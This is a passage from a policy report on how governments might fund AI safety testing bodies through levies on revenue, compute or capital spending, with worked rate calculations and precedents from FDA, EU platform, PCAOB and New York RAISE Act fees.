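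The RAISE Act blocks several easy ways to stay under its thresholds. Revenue includes that of affiliates, so a large group can't avoid the threshold by putting its models in a small subsidiary. The operations count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards a model for good results), so a developer can't avoid it by doing a small first run and adding the rest afterwards. But an affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares its owner, so the revenue of a wealthy investor with a minority stake and no control doesn't count.

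A developer must also meet both conditions before it pays, so a laboratory with a huge model and few sales pays nothing, and neither does a rich company that gets strong results from less computing. A federal disclosure bill is broader. Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* explains that the bill would cover any company whose model met one of four criteria: capabilities that could pose serious risks, more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, or more than 10²⁶ training operations. These criteria are harder to avoid but less suitable for deciding who pays, because a free model can reach 10 million downloads without earning its developer anything.

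Any threshold set at a fixed number of operations will also become outdated. As chips get cheaper, more companies will exceed it, and as training methods improve, some dangerous models will fall below it. A law could let the regulator revise the threshold each year under stated criteria, and phase in the charge above it.

### Open models and mixed businesses

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, complicate a charge on sales because the developer may earn nothing while other companies run the model for profit. Casar's bill would charge a company that deploys an open-weight model if it does so to reduce its workforce costs. That condition fits a jobs programme, but it would be hard to enforce in a safety levy, since a company could claim it had adopted the model to serve more customers. It is also irrelevant to the risk. A hospital that replaced ten clerks with a model would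 pay, while a research group that used the same model to hunt for software flaws might not.

Disclosure bills tend to impose lighter requirements on open models. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act*, a U.S. congressional bill posted on Representative Don Beyer's website, exempts fully open-source models and requires the regulator to write separate provisions for models built on other models. An exemption makes less sense for a levy, because testing an open model costs as much as testing a closed one, and its developer cannot recall the copies if testers find a fault. A levy on training compute would cover the original developer however it released the model, as long as the government could collect from that developer.

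Fine-tuners adapt an existing model to a narrower job, usually with a small fraction of the original computing. New York defines a frontier developer by the computing power that a person has used, or intends to use, to train a frontier model. On a natural reading, a clinic that adapts a giant model for medical notes would not qualify. Casar's bill also covers companies that modify large models, which is reasonable where they earn large sums from the result. Charging every small fine-tuner a safety levy would require many invoices and raise little money.

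It is hard to decide how much of a conglomerate's revenue counts as AI revenue, which Faivre and Cen call the problem of defining "AI-ness". A company that sells office software and an AI assistant together for $30 a month can attribute $5 of the price to AI for the levy and $15 when it talks to investors. A rule could require it to use the assistant's separate price, if there is one. Charging the levy on total revenue would avoid the problem, but Amazon's share of the levy would then grow when it sold more groceries. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* reports that Sanders would require companies to split off their AI businesses. That would make AI sales easier to identify, but it is a very large step to take just to fund testing.

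### Who bears the cost

The company that pays a levy may recover the money from its customers or suppliers. Economists call the final distribution of the cost its incidence. In a simple competitive market, where S is the percentage by which supply rises when prices rise by 1 percent, and D is the percentage by which demand then falls, the buyers' portion is:

Buyers' share = S ÷ (S + D)

Suppose a developer owes $2 on $100 of tokens, S is 3 and D is 1. Buyers bear three-quarters of the charge, or $1.50. If they can easily switch to an exempt rival, D might be 9, and they would bear only $0.50. These values are invented, and frontier AI has too few sellers for the formula to be more than a guide. It still shows why the threshold affects more than the companies near it. An exempt competitor makes it harder for companies above the threshold to raise their prices.

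Casar's bill is partly meant to raise the price of AI. His office says the tax would help cancel out the tax break that companies get when they automate a job, which can happen only if AI becomes more expensive for employers. A safety levy doesn't need to raise prices. The Tax Policy Center notes that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike, so a hospital would pay on the same terms as a spammer. A fixed annual charge doesn't increase when a developer sells more tokens. A developer that already charges the most profitable price would therefore have little to gain by raising it, so shareholders would probably bear most of the cost.

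Charges on equipment can be passed on through more companies. A chip importer may pass the levy on to a data-centre owner, who adds it to a developer's rent, and the developer may then raise prices for everyone. Faivre and Cen therefore advise lawmakers to consider who will ultimately bear the cost, as well as how easy the levy is to collect, when choosing who pays it.

### What the 2026 proposals would fund

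Most American and European proposals for charges on AI would use the money for something other than safety. The table lists the main proposals, none of which is law.

| Proposal | Base | Use of the money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Token value or AI revenue | Jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and care | Bill introduced in August 2026 |
| Bridgewater's token tax | AI use | Shares in AI companies for citizens | Company paper and informal talks |
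| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Contributions from technology firms | Workers, infrastructure and the environment | Part of a policy roadmap |
| Arthur Mensch's levy | Revenue from AI in Europe | New creative work and culture | Newspaper article |
| Salinas's electricity tax | Data-centre power use | Public lands, housing, waste clean-up and infrastructure | Bill introduced in August 2026 |
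| Senator Ron Wyden's excise tax | Data-centre gross receipts | Displaced workers named as a priority | Draft for comment |

Casar's bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), is the most detailed. It would count as a levy under the definition used here because all the receipts go into a trust fund for its jobs programme. The House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced. The tax rates would rise with unemployment, which suits a jobs programme. But a testing body's costs depend on how many new models there are and how hard they are to test, and neither has a fixed relation to the job market.

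HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026) reports that Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge funds, estimates that a 35 percent token tax could raise up to $600 billion by 2030. Raising that much would require about $1.7 trillion of taxed AI use, and critics doubt that governments could measure that use. The underlying paper appears to be *Our Thoughts on What Is Likely the Most Important Policy Decision of Our Lifetime*, published by Bridgewater in August and credited to its co-chief investment officer Greg Jensen, its chief executive Nir Bar Dea and two colleagues. Its stated aims include preventing "catastrophic safety accidents", but the tax would mainly buy shares for citizens. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership* reports that, for safety, the firm wants the government to interview laboratory staff regularly. The firm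 also suggests closer scrutiny of any company with more than about 5 percent of American or global AI computing capacity, which could serve as another threshold for a levy.

Mensch runs Mistral, a French AI developer that would have to pay the levy he proposes. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* says it would apply to every commercial provider that markets or operates models in Europe, including American and Chinese ones. In return, developers would be protected from liability for training on material accessible online. They would thus be paying for legal permission, which a safety levy should not offer. The European Parliament has rejected the idea of a global licence that would let developers train on creative work for a flat payment.

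A few proposals come closer to addressing safety. The Asset's *Taxing AI to serve public good* lists safer models among the things an AI tax could encourage, alongside help for displaced workers and cleaner energy. Weinberg, in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, would put the money in a reserved fund and decide later how to help displaced workers. That could get a law passed sooner, but a safety levy run this way would have no budget on which to base its rate. Any of these taxes might pass Congress more easily than a new safety rule. Faivre and Cen note that major tax bills can pass by simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while other bills often need a larger majority to overcome a filibuster.

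### Choosing a base for oversight

A levy that funds oversight needs steady income and reliable records, and it should fall on the companies whose models require testing. Revenue is the best-documented basis for a levy, while training compute best identifies frontier developers. A government could therefore use training compute to decide which companies pay, and AI revenue to divide an approved budget among them. A minimum payment would ensure that laboratories with few sales also contribute.

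Suppose three developers with AI revenue of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion split a $28 million budget in proportion to revenue. They pay $16.8 million, $8.4 million and $2.8 million. If the largest hides $10 billion of its revenue, its bill falls to about $15.6 million and the others make up the difference. Avoidance then makes the charge less fair but doesn't reduce the testers' funding.

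| Base | Who has the records | What escapes | How a company pays less | Value for funding oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers and cloud providers | Running models, in-house tests | Trains more efficiently or abroad | Good for listing payers, poor for steady income |
| Capital spending | Company accountants | Rented machines, existing equipment | Leases or delays building | Easy to collect, but poorly aimed |
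| AI revenue | Company accountants | Unsold models, free use | Attributes sales to other products | Best for dividing costs |
| Tokens sold | Sellers' billing systems | Training, in-house use | Keeps models internal | Misses much of the risky work |
| Chips | Chip makers and customs | Installed chips, chips abroad | Buys exempt designs or rents abroad | Few payers, but uneven income |
| Data-centre electricity | Utilities | Sites abroad, possibly self-generated power | Saves power or moves | Steady, but charges ordinary computing too |
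| Company shares | Share registers | Developers without shares | Changes its legal form | Poor, because salaries need cash |

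## How the rate is set and what it would raise

Once a government has chosen a base, it can fix the rate and accept whatever income follows, or fix the income and let the rate move. Call company i's base bᵢ (its AI revenue, for instance) and the rate r. With a fixed rate:

Company i's bill = r × bᵢ

Total income = r × (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

With cost recovery, a legislature or regulator first approves a budget B. Each company then pays B times its share of the base:

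Company i's bill = B × bᵢ ÷ (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

### When a payer leaves

Suppose four companies have a combined $100 billion of AI revenue and a testing body needs $400 million. A fixed rate of 0.4 percent would charge them the same amounts as cost recovery. Then suppose the largest company leaves, perhaps because it moves abroad or gives up frontier work.

| Company | Share of base | Bill before | Fixed rate, after | Cost recovery, after |
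|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 40% | $160 million | – | – |
| Second | 30% | $120 million | $120 million | $200 million |
| Third | 20% | $80 million | $80 million | $133 million |
| Smallest | 10% | $40 million | $40 million | $67 million |
| Total | 100% | $400 million | $240 million | $400 million |

With a fixed rate, a 40 percent drop in the base cuts the body's income by 40 percent, although its laboratory costs as much to run as before. Cost recovery protects the budget but raises the remaining companies' bills by two-thirds. That may persuade another company to leave, which would raise the rate again. Contribution rates in American telecoms have risen as their base shrank. If the base doubled instead, a fixed rate would bring in $800 million, while cost recovery would halve the rate to 0.2 percent.

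Cost recovery also weakens the incentive to hide revenue. If the largest company conceals $1 billion of its $40 billion, it saves $4 million under a fixed rate. Under cost recovery it saves only $2.4 million, because the rate rises on the revenue it still reports. Its rivals pay that $2.4 million instead, so they have a reason to tell the regulator about suspicious accounts.

### Estimates for a charge on capital spending

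A rate of 0.05 percent on the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026 would raise about $362 million a year. This estimate is based on company plans, which changed during the year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the four companies' combined plans at more than $640 billion in January and $720–740 billion by the end of October. At the same rate, the expected income would have grown from about $320 million to $360–370 million.

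At the October figures, Amazon would owe $110 million, Alphabet about $100 million, Microsoft $85 million and Meta about $70 million. All four amounts are above the $10 million to $50 million per company that Koivula and Tlaie expected when they proposed the rate in July 2025. Their estimate was lower because the leading companies' capital spending then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion.

Part of the gap comes from how spending is defined. Koivula and Tlaie wanted to count only spending on general-purpose AI, but the published totals include much other spending. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the group's $78.7 billion of capital spending, according to Fitzgerald. Counting only the cloud division would cut Amazon's charge for the quarter from $39 million to $26 million, though some of that would still be for spending on ordinary cloud services.

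Koivula and Tlaie defended their rate by noting that the resulting bills would roughly match what large American listed companies pay their auditors. The comparison suggests that companies could tolerate the charge, but it isn't based on what testing costs. Spending has since grown so much that the same rate produces far larger bills, and a government would need a separate reason to think the testers need the extra money.

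### Estimates for a charge on revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the data centres they use, so a charge on revenue would reach them more directly. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its amended share prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's was $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). At that rate, their combined annual revenue would be about $108 billion.

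| Base | Size | Raised at 0.05% | Rate needed for $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of four companies, 2026 plans | $725 billion | $362 million | 0.055% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, third-quarter revenue times four | $108 billion | $54 million | 0.37% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, latest annualised revenue | $131 billion | $66 million | 0.31% |

The OpenAI figure is unaudited and comes from an unnamed person familiar with the accounts. Anthropic's quarterly figure is almost certainly unaudited too, because American rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus but accept unaudited results for part of a year.

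Annualised revenue is even less reliable. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, explains that OpenAI's measure adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent use. People familiar with the matter put that measure at $50 billion at the end of November. Anthropic reported $81 billion for the end of October in its prospectus, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

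On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that sources put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. OpenAI's finance chief later said it was close to $50 billion at the end of that month. At a rate of 0.4 percent, the $20 billion difference would change the amount raised by $80 million, a fifth of the budget in the worked example. A levy should therefore use revenue from audited accounts.

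The law would have to define revenue the same way for every developer, because even audited figures can be calculated by different methods. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $20. At 0.4 percent, a developer that reports the full price owes 40 cents, and one that reports only its own share owes 32 cents.

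The choice of year matters even more while developers grow this fast. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*, and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss*. A 0.4 percent charge on the previous year's revenue would have cost the company $18 million in 2026, compared with $133 million if the same rate had applied to revenue from those nine months. A tax office could send provisional bills based on recent quarters and correct them after auditors sign the annual accounts.

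Both developers make operating losses, but a revenue charge would add little to them. At 0.4 percent, Anthropic would have owed $68 million for the third quarter, which would have widened its $567 million operating loss by 12 percent. OpenAI would have owed $40 million, against an operating loss that iXBT reports as $10.9 billion.

### Steadying the income

Nobody knows whether AI investment will keep rising. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies could invest as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Yet 52 percent of the fund managers the bank surveyed in November 2026 expected at least one of these companies to announce an investment cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*.

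In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle also spent more on capital projects ($556.9 billion) than their operations generated ($542.9 billion), according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. It was the first such shortfall Reuters had found since 2011. A company that borrows to build data centres may have to stop building when lenders lose confidence.

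A 0.05 percent levy would raise $582 million if spending reached Bank of America's upper estimate, but only $181 million if spending fell to half of its 2026 level. A testing body can't hire and dismiss specialists fast enough to match such changes in revenue, so a fixed-rate levy needs some way to keep the body's budget steady.

- Caps and floors limit how far total income can move. Suppose the law sets a floor of $300 million and a cap of $500 million. At $1,163 billion of capital spending, the cap would bring the rate down to 0.043 percent. At $500 billion, the floor would raise it to 0.06 percent. Outside the band the levy works like cost recovery, and companies pay a higher rate just when their business is weakest. The government could make up the shortfall itself, but the body would then depend on the appropriations that the levy was meant to replace.
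- A cap on one company's share limits the damage if that company leaves. In the worked example, a limit of 35 percent would cut the largest bill from $160 million to $140 million and divide the other $20 million among the three smaller companies.
- Averaging the base over several years smooths a charge on capital spending, but it suits young developers badly. Anthropic's average revenue for 2023 to 2025 was $1.7 billion, about a twentieth of what it earned in the first nine months of 2026.
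- Multi-year budgets let managers sign longer contracts. A legislature could approve $1.2 billion for three years instead of $400 million three times. If the body then spent $370 million in the first year, it could carry the other $30 million forward or take it off the next bills. Without such a rule, managers may rush to spend whatever is left in the last weeks of the year.
- Reserves hold back money from good years for bad ones. The law could set a target size, as it does for funds that deal with failing banks, and lower the rate once the fund reached it.

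The next table shows how a reserve would change during an invented boom and slump. The rate is 0.05 percent and the body spends $350 million every year.

| Year | Capital spending | Levy income | Reserve at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $725 billion | $362.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 2 | $1,000 billion | $500 million | $162.5 million |
| 3 | $600 billion | $300 million | $112.5 million |
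| 4 | $500 billion | $250 million | $12.5 million |

The reserve barely lasts, and it does so only because the boom comes first. If capital spending fell to $500 billion in the second year, the fund would be $87.5 million short. A new levy therefore needs a government loan or a starting grant until its fund has built up a reserve.

### Living on an endowment

An endowment is a stock of capital that an institution invests and keeps, spending only the return. If C is the yearly spending and R the real return (the return after inflation), the capital needed is:

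Endowment = C ÷ R

Spending $400 million a year requires an endowment of $10 billion at a 4 percent real return, or $13.3 billion at 3 percent. These figures hold only if costs rise no faster than prices in general, which is doubtful for the pay of AI specialists. If the body's costs grew 2 percent a year faster than inflation, the endowment would have to grow at that rate too. At a 4 percent return, that would leave only 2 percent to spend, so the endowment would need to be $20 billion.

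A levy that raised $362 million a year would take about 19 years to build up $10 billion, even if the fund earned 4 percent and spent nothing on testing. A one-time charge would raise the money faster. Ten billion dollars is about 1.4 percent of the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026, or an eighth of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised by selling shares to the public in November. But $10 billion is also far more than any government now spends on AI testing, and a legislature might hesitate to give that much to a body with no track record.

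An endowment that held no AI shares would end the reliance on a yearly vote and on the AI business cycle. If it did hold them, a slump in the industry would shrink its capital, and it would have a financial interest in the companies it tested. Koivula and Tlaie list equity stakes among the things that can compromise an assessor. A fund that invests elsewhere can still lose money. If it lost a fifth of its $10 billion in the first year, the 4 percent rule would allow it to spend $320 million instead of $400 million.

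### How large a budget

The $400 million in these examples is an assumption. A better figure would start from the work and add up its costs:

Budget = staff × cost per person + chips × hours × price per chip-hour + facilities + outside work

The next table applies the formula to two imaginary bodies. Its inputs are assumptions, except for the smaller staff number, which matches Pour Demain's recommendation for the EU. The cost per person covers salary, benefits and office costs. The computing cost is based on each chip running all year at $2.50 an hour.

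| Cost | Small body | Large body |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 160 at $300,000: $48 million | 500 at $400,000: $200 million |
| Computing | 1,000 chips: $22 million | 5,000 chips: $110 million |
| Secure facilities | $10 million | $40 million |
| Outside assessors and research | $20 million | $150 million |
| Total | $100 million | $500 million |

The small body could test major releases and run a reporting scheme. The large one could also pay for long-term research and investigate several accidents at once. NIST's budget request is a rough check on the smaller total. If the extra $17 million for the American centre pays for NIST's 34 new AI posts, each post costs about $500,000, including computing and contracts. The small body would cost $625,000 per employee, and the difference is plausible because it would also run secure laboratories and make grants.

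Existing AI bodies have budgets near or below the small body's. Britain's institute spends about $80 million a year. Faivre and Cen give NIST's 2027 request for AI as $73 million, including the centre's part. These sums may be too low, since they depend on what finance ministries would allow as well as on what the work requires. The work can also grow after a government sets the budget. Christoph points out, for example, that the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law, gives the AI Office more systems to supervise.

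Regulators in older industries have decades of experience with inspection costs, but their budgets are hard to translate into an estimate for AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends roughly $1 billion a year and oversees just over 90 power reactors, or about $10 million per reactor, though some of the money goes to overseeing medical and industrial uses of radioactive material. Applying that figure to AI gives about $120 million a year if each of twelve tested frontier models counts as a reactor, or about $50 million if each of five developers does. The comparison is also difficult because developers replace their models within months, while a reactor changes little in a decade.

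These estimates suggest that a mature body in a large country would cost about $100 million to $500 million. Most of the range reflects different choices about what the body should do. Cost estimates alone aren't enough to make those choices, because they leave out the benefits that Samuelson's rule also includes.

### How fast a new body can grow

A new body couldn't spend even $100 million well in its first year. It could buy computing power fairly quickly, but qualified staff are scarce, as NIST's allowance for vacant posts suggests.

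Suppose a body starts with 70 people, about as many as NIST had working on AI in 2025, and can grow by half each year without lowering its standards. At $500,000 per person, its annual costs would rise from $35 million in the first year to $177 million in the fifth, for a total of about $460 million. A 0.05 percent charge on $725 billion a year would collect $1.8 billion over those five years. Managers would have about $1.35 billion more than they could use, and would be under pressure to spend it on weak projects or let the government take it back.

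Cost recovery avoids the surplus because the approved budget determines the bills. A fixed-rate levy could start at 0.005 percent of capital spending and rise to about 0.025 percent by the fifth year. The law could instead require the full amount from the start and direct the surplus to an endowment, which would then hold more than a tenth of the $10 billion it needs.

Faster hiring could also add little testing overall. If a new body recruits 20 evaluators from METR and 20 from developers' own safety teams, the total number of evaluators stays the same. The recruits may do more good in a body that publishes its results, but the total grows only when someone trains new people. Part of the early budgets should therefore go to training, even though the first trainees would need some years before they could lead an evaluation.

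## Fees that pay for oversight

Several older industries pay for their regulators through cost-recovery fees. American drug companies pay for reviews of new medicines, large online platforms pay the European Commission to supervise them, and companies listed on American stock markets pay for the body that inspects their auditors. New York will start charging AI developers a similar fee in 2027.

### Drug reviews and their deadlines

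No company may sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. By the early 1990s that decision often took more than two years, partly because the agency had too few reviewers. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge companies and spend the money on reviews. The industry accepted the charge because the agency promised faster decisions.

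FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the current rates. A company that applies for approval in fiscal 2027 pays $4,600,753 if the application needs clinical data and half as much if it doesn't. Once the FDA approves the drug, the company also pays $416,857 a year for each strength it sells, up to five per application. A drug sold in three strengths therefore costs about $1.25 million a year. Drugs for rare diseases are generally exempt from the application fee, and a small business can ask for a waiver on its first application.

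The law sets a base sum for the whole programme and a method for adjusting it. According to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, the base for 2027 is $1.515 billion, almost 6 percent more than in 2026. Application fees must bring in a fifth of the total and yearly product fees the rest. The FDA sets each rate by dividing that share by the number of payments it expects. Both rates fell in 2027 even though the base rose. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA user fees announced for 2027* (2026) says the reasons may be staff cuts at the agency and a recovery in the number of paying applicants. It adds that the FDA predicts applications from a ten-year average, which stops one quiet year from pushing up the fee.

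The FDA sends its yearly invoices in August. Payment is due on 1 October or after Congress passes a spending law that allows the agency to collect the fees, whichever is later. Congress requires the FDA to spend a minimum amount of ordinary tax money on reviews before it can use the fees. A legislature worried that an AI levy would replace existing funding could copy that condition.

The deadlines come from a separate agreement on performance goals, which the FDA negotiates with the industry every five years and sends to Congress before the vote on renewing the fees. The main goal is to act on 90 percent of standard applications within ten months and 90 percent of priority applications within six. For most novel drugs, these periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete. The agency can meet a deadline by turning a drug down, and a drug is not automatically approved if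 the agency misses one. But the FDA reports its results publicly, and a poor record would weaken its position in the next negotiation.

The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The extra reviewers and the deadlines were introduced together, so it's unclear from these figures how much each contributed.

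Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined whether the deadlines also made approvals less safe. Their 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, showed that approvals had bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. The researchers then compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at any other time, and reported the differences as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

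| Later problem | Odds ratio in the original article | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning (the FDA's most serious) | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2 in 100 drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10 in 100 of those approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. The intervals are very wide because withdrawals are rare, so misclassifying a few drugs could change the result a lot.

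The study's data contained errors. In July 2008 the journal printed a letter from FDA staff challenging the data and the conclusion, along with a correction from Carpenter and his colleagues, who stood by their main finding. The original ratios are therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other researchers again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

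Neither study was an experiment. A drug with worrying trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be undecided when the deadline approaches, and it may be riskier whatever the reviewers do. Any overall harm also seems to have been limited. The GAO found that companies had withdrawn 3.10 percent of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees began and 3.47 percent of those approved in the eight years after. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2005 that faster approvals had saved up to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. On this evidence, the fees probably did more good than harm, but a fixed deadline seems to have led to some hurried decisions.

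For the first ten years, the spending rules barred the FDA from using the fees to watch for problems in drugs already on sale, although faster approval made that work more important. Congress relaxed the restriction in 2002 and again in 2007. The GAO found that other FDA programmes had meanwhile received a shrinking share of the agency's resources, partly because the agency had to maintain its spending on reviews to keep the fees.

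The FDA's authority to charge the fees next expires in September 2027. If Congress let it lapse, the agency would lose the money that pays many of its reviewers, so the FDA has a strong reason to reach an agreement that the industry will support.

### The European platform fee

The EU's Digital Services Act makes the Commission the supervisor of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. As SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025) explains, the companies pay an annual fee to cover the cost, and the number of users determines how much each one owes. The calculation has two main steps:

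Fee before the limit = cost of supervision × the service's users ÷ users of all supervised services

Limit = 0.05% × the provider's worldwide net income in the previous year

Suppose supervision costs €40 million and three companies have 200 million, 100 million and 100 million users. They owe €20 million, €10 million and €10 million. If one of the smaller companies made a loss, its limit is zero and it pays nothing. The Commission then divides the missing €10 million between the other two, which owe €26.7 million and €13.3 million if their own limits allow it. The largest company would need a profit of at least €53 billion to owe €26.7 million.

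The fee for 2023, the first year, totalled about €45 million. Meta and TikTok took the Commission to the EU's General Court. Meta complained publicly that loss-making companies could pay nothing, even if they had many users and needed a lot of supervision, leaving other companies to pay more.

The companies won on a narrower point when the court annulled the decisions setting the 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on 10 September 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). The Commission had put its method of counting users in those decisions, which it sent to individual companies. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee and so belonged in a delegated act. The Commission adopts such general regulations under powers in the original law, and the European Parliament or the member states can block them. The EU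 General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) concerns this relationship between the Digital Services Act, the Commission's 2023 regulation on fees and the count of monthly users.

Both companies still had to pay after the ruling. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that the judges found no error in the duty to pay for 2023. They kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, so the Commission did not have to return the money while it corrected the rules. The Commission called the change a formal correction. It would next write the counting method into a delegated act and then issue new fee decisions.

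Because of the error, the Commission lost a court case and had at least a year of extra work. It could have avoided both by publishing its method in the proper form at the start. The court's interim order prevented much greater damage, because an immediate refund would have left staff costs unfunded. A new AI fee would need a similar safeguard, since a large developer could easily afford to challenge its first bill.

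### The fee created after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after its auditors approved misleading accounts. Until then, audit firms had reviewed each other's work. After another scandal, at the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

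Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* explains that section 109 of the act lets the board charge an accounting support fee to listed companies and to brokers and dealers. In 2026, listed companies owe $280.3 million, and brokers and dealers owe $25.7 million. Each listed company's share depends on its market value, and the smallest companies pay nothing. If a company were worth $1 trillion and all the paying companies together were worth $70 trillion, it would owe one-seventieth of the $280.3 million, or about $4 million.

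Most of the money therefore comes from the audit firms' clients, while the board inspects the audit firms, so a firm can't threaten to withhold the fee after a bad inspection. Congress also kept the board from profiting from the fines it collects by requiring that they go to scholarships for accounting students. In AI, the closest equivalent would be to charge large businesses that use models and use the money to inspect the developers. This would make the regulator less dependent on the companies it tests, but many more companies would have to pay.

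The board proposes a budget each year, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, approves it. PCAOB (2025) put its 2026 budget at $362.1 million. *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) reports that the SEC approved this budget on 22 January, and that it was 9.4 percent smaller than the previous year's. The support fee fell much further, from $375.9 million to $306.0 million, so the board had to find the other $56 million from sources such as its reserves. The board expected to have 817 staff at the end of 2026, down from 864 a year earlier.

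Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026* reports that the budget cut the chair's salary by 52 percent and the other board members' salaries by 42 percent. The acting chair, George Botic, linked the lower fee to these pay cuts. But the board has only five members, so the pay cuts can account for very little of a $70 million reduction.

Political pressure is a better explanation. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its work into the SEC. The Senate dropped the plan after its parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that it did not qualify for budget reconciliation. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, then said that the support fee "functions as a tax", according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). Atkins's *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (2026) calls the cuts an initial step in returning the board to its core mission.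 The fee meant that the board did not have to ask Congress for money each year, but the SEC could still cut its budget. Requiring approval also restrains a regulator whose costs others pay, so a law on AI fees should keep that requirement and make the approving body explain any large cut.

### What New York will charge AI developers

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Section 1428 of the act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the operating expenses of administering the act, including all direct and indirect costs.

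A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. The act covers models that developers build or run even partly in the state, so a company isn't exempt just because its headquarters are in California.

"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the act doesn't specify in proportion to what. The department could use revenue, the number of frontier models, or equal shares. If the office cost $10 million and five companies had to pay, with revenue of $400 billion, $200 billion, $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion, equal shares would be $2 million each. Shares based on revenue would be $5.7 million for the largest company and about $143,000 for the smallest, which might have the more dangerous model. The act also doesn't cap the total or any one company's share.

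The office can make rules, so it can settle these details before it sends the first bills. The EU's experience suggests that it should publish the method as a formal rule and let companies comment on it. New York's courts apply different law from the EU's General Court, but a large developer would have an obvious argument against the fee if the office hadn't disclosed the formula before billing it.

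The department already bills the industries it has regulated for longer, under a law reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*. Insurers based in the state pay for insurance supervision in proportion to the premiums they collect there. Banks and virtual-currency firms pay for their own supervision in proportions the head of the department considers "just and reasonable". Companies generally pay in four equal instalments on set dates, based on the estimated yearly cost, with the first due before the financial year begins. The department corrects the bills once it knows the actual cost. If a company is 30 days late, the department may suspend its licence.

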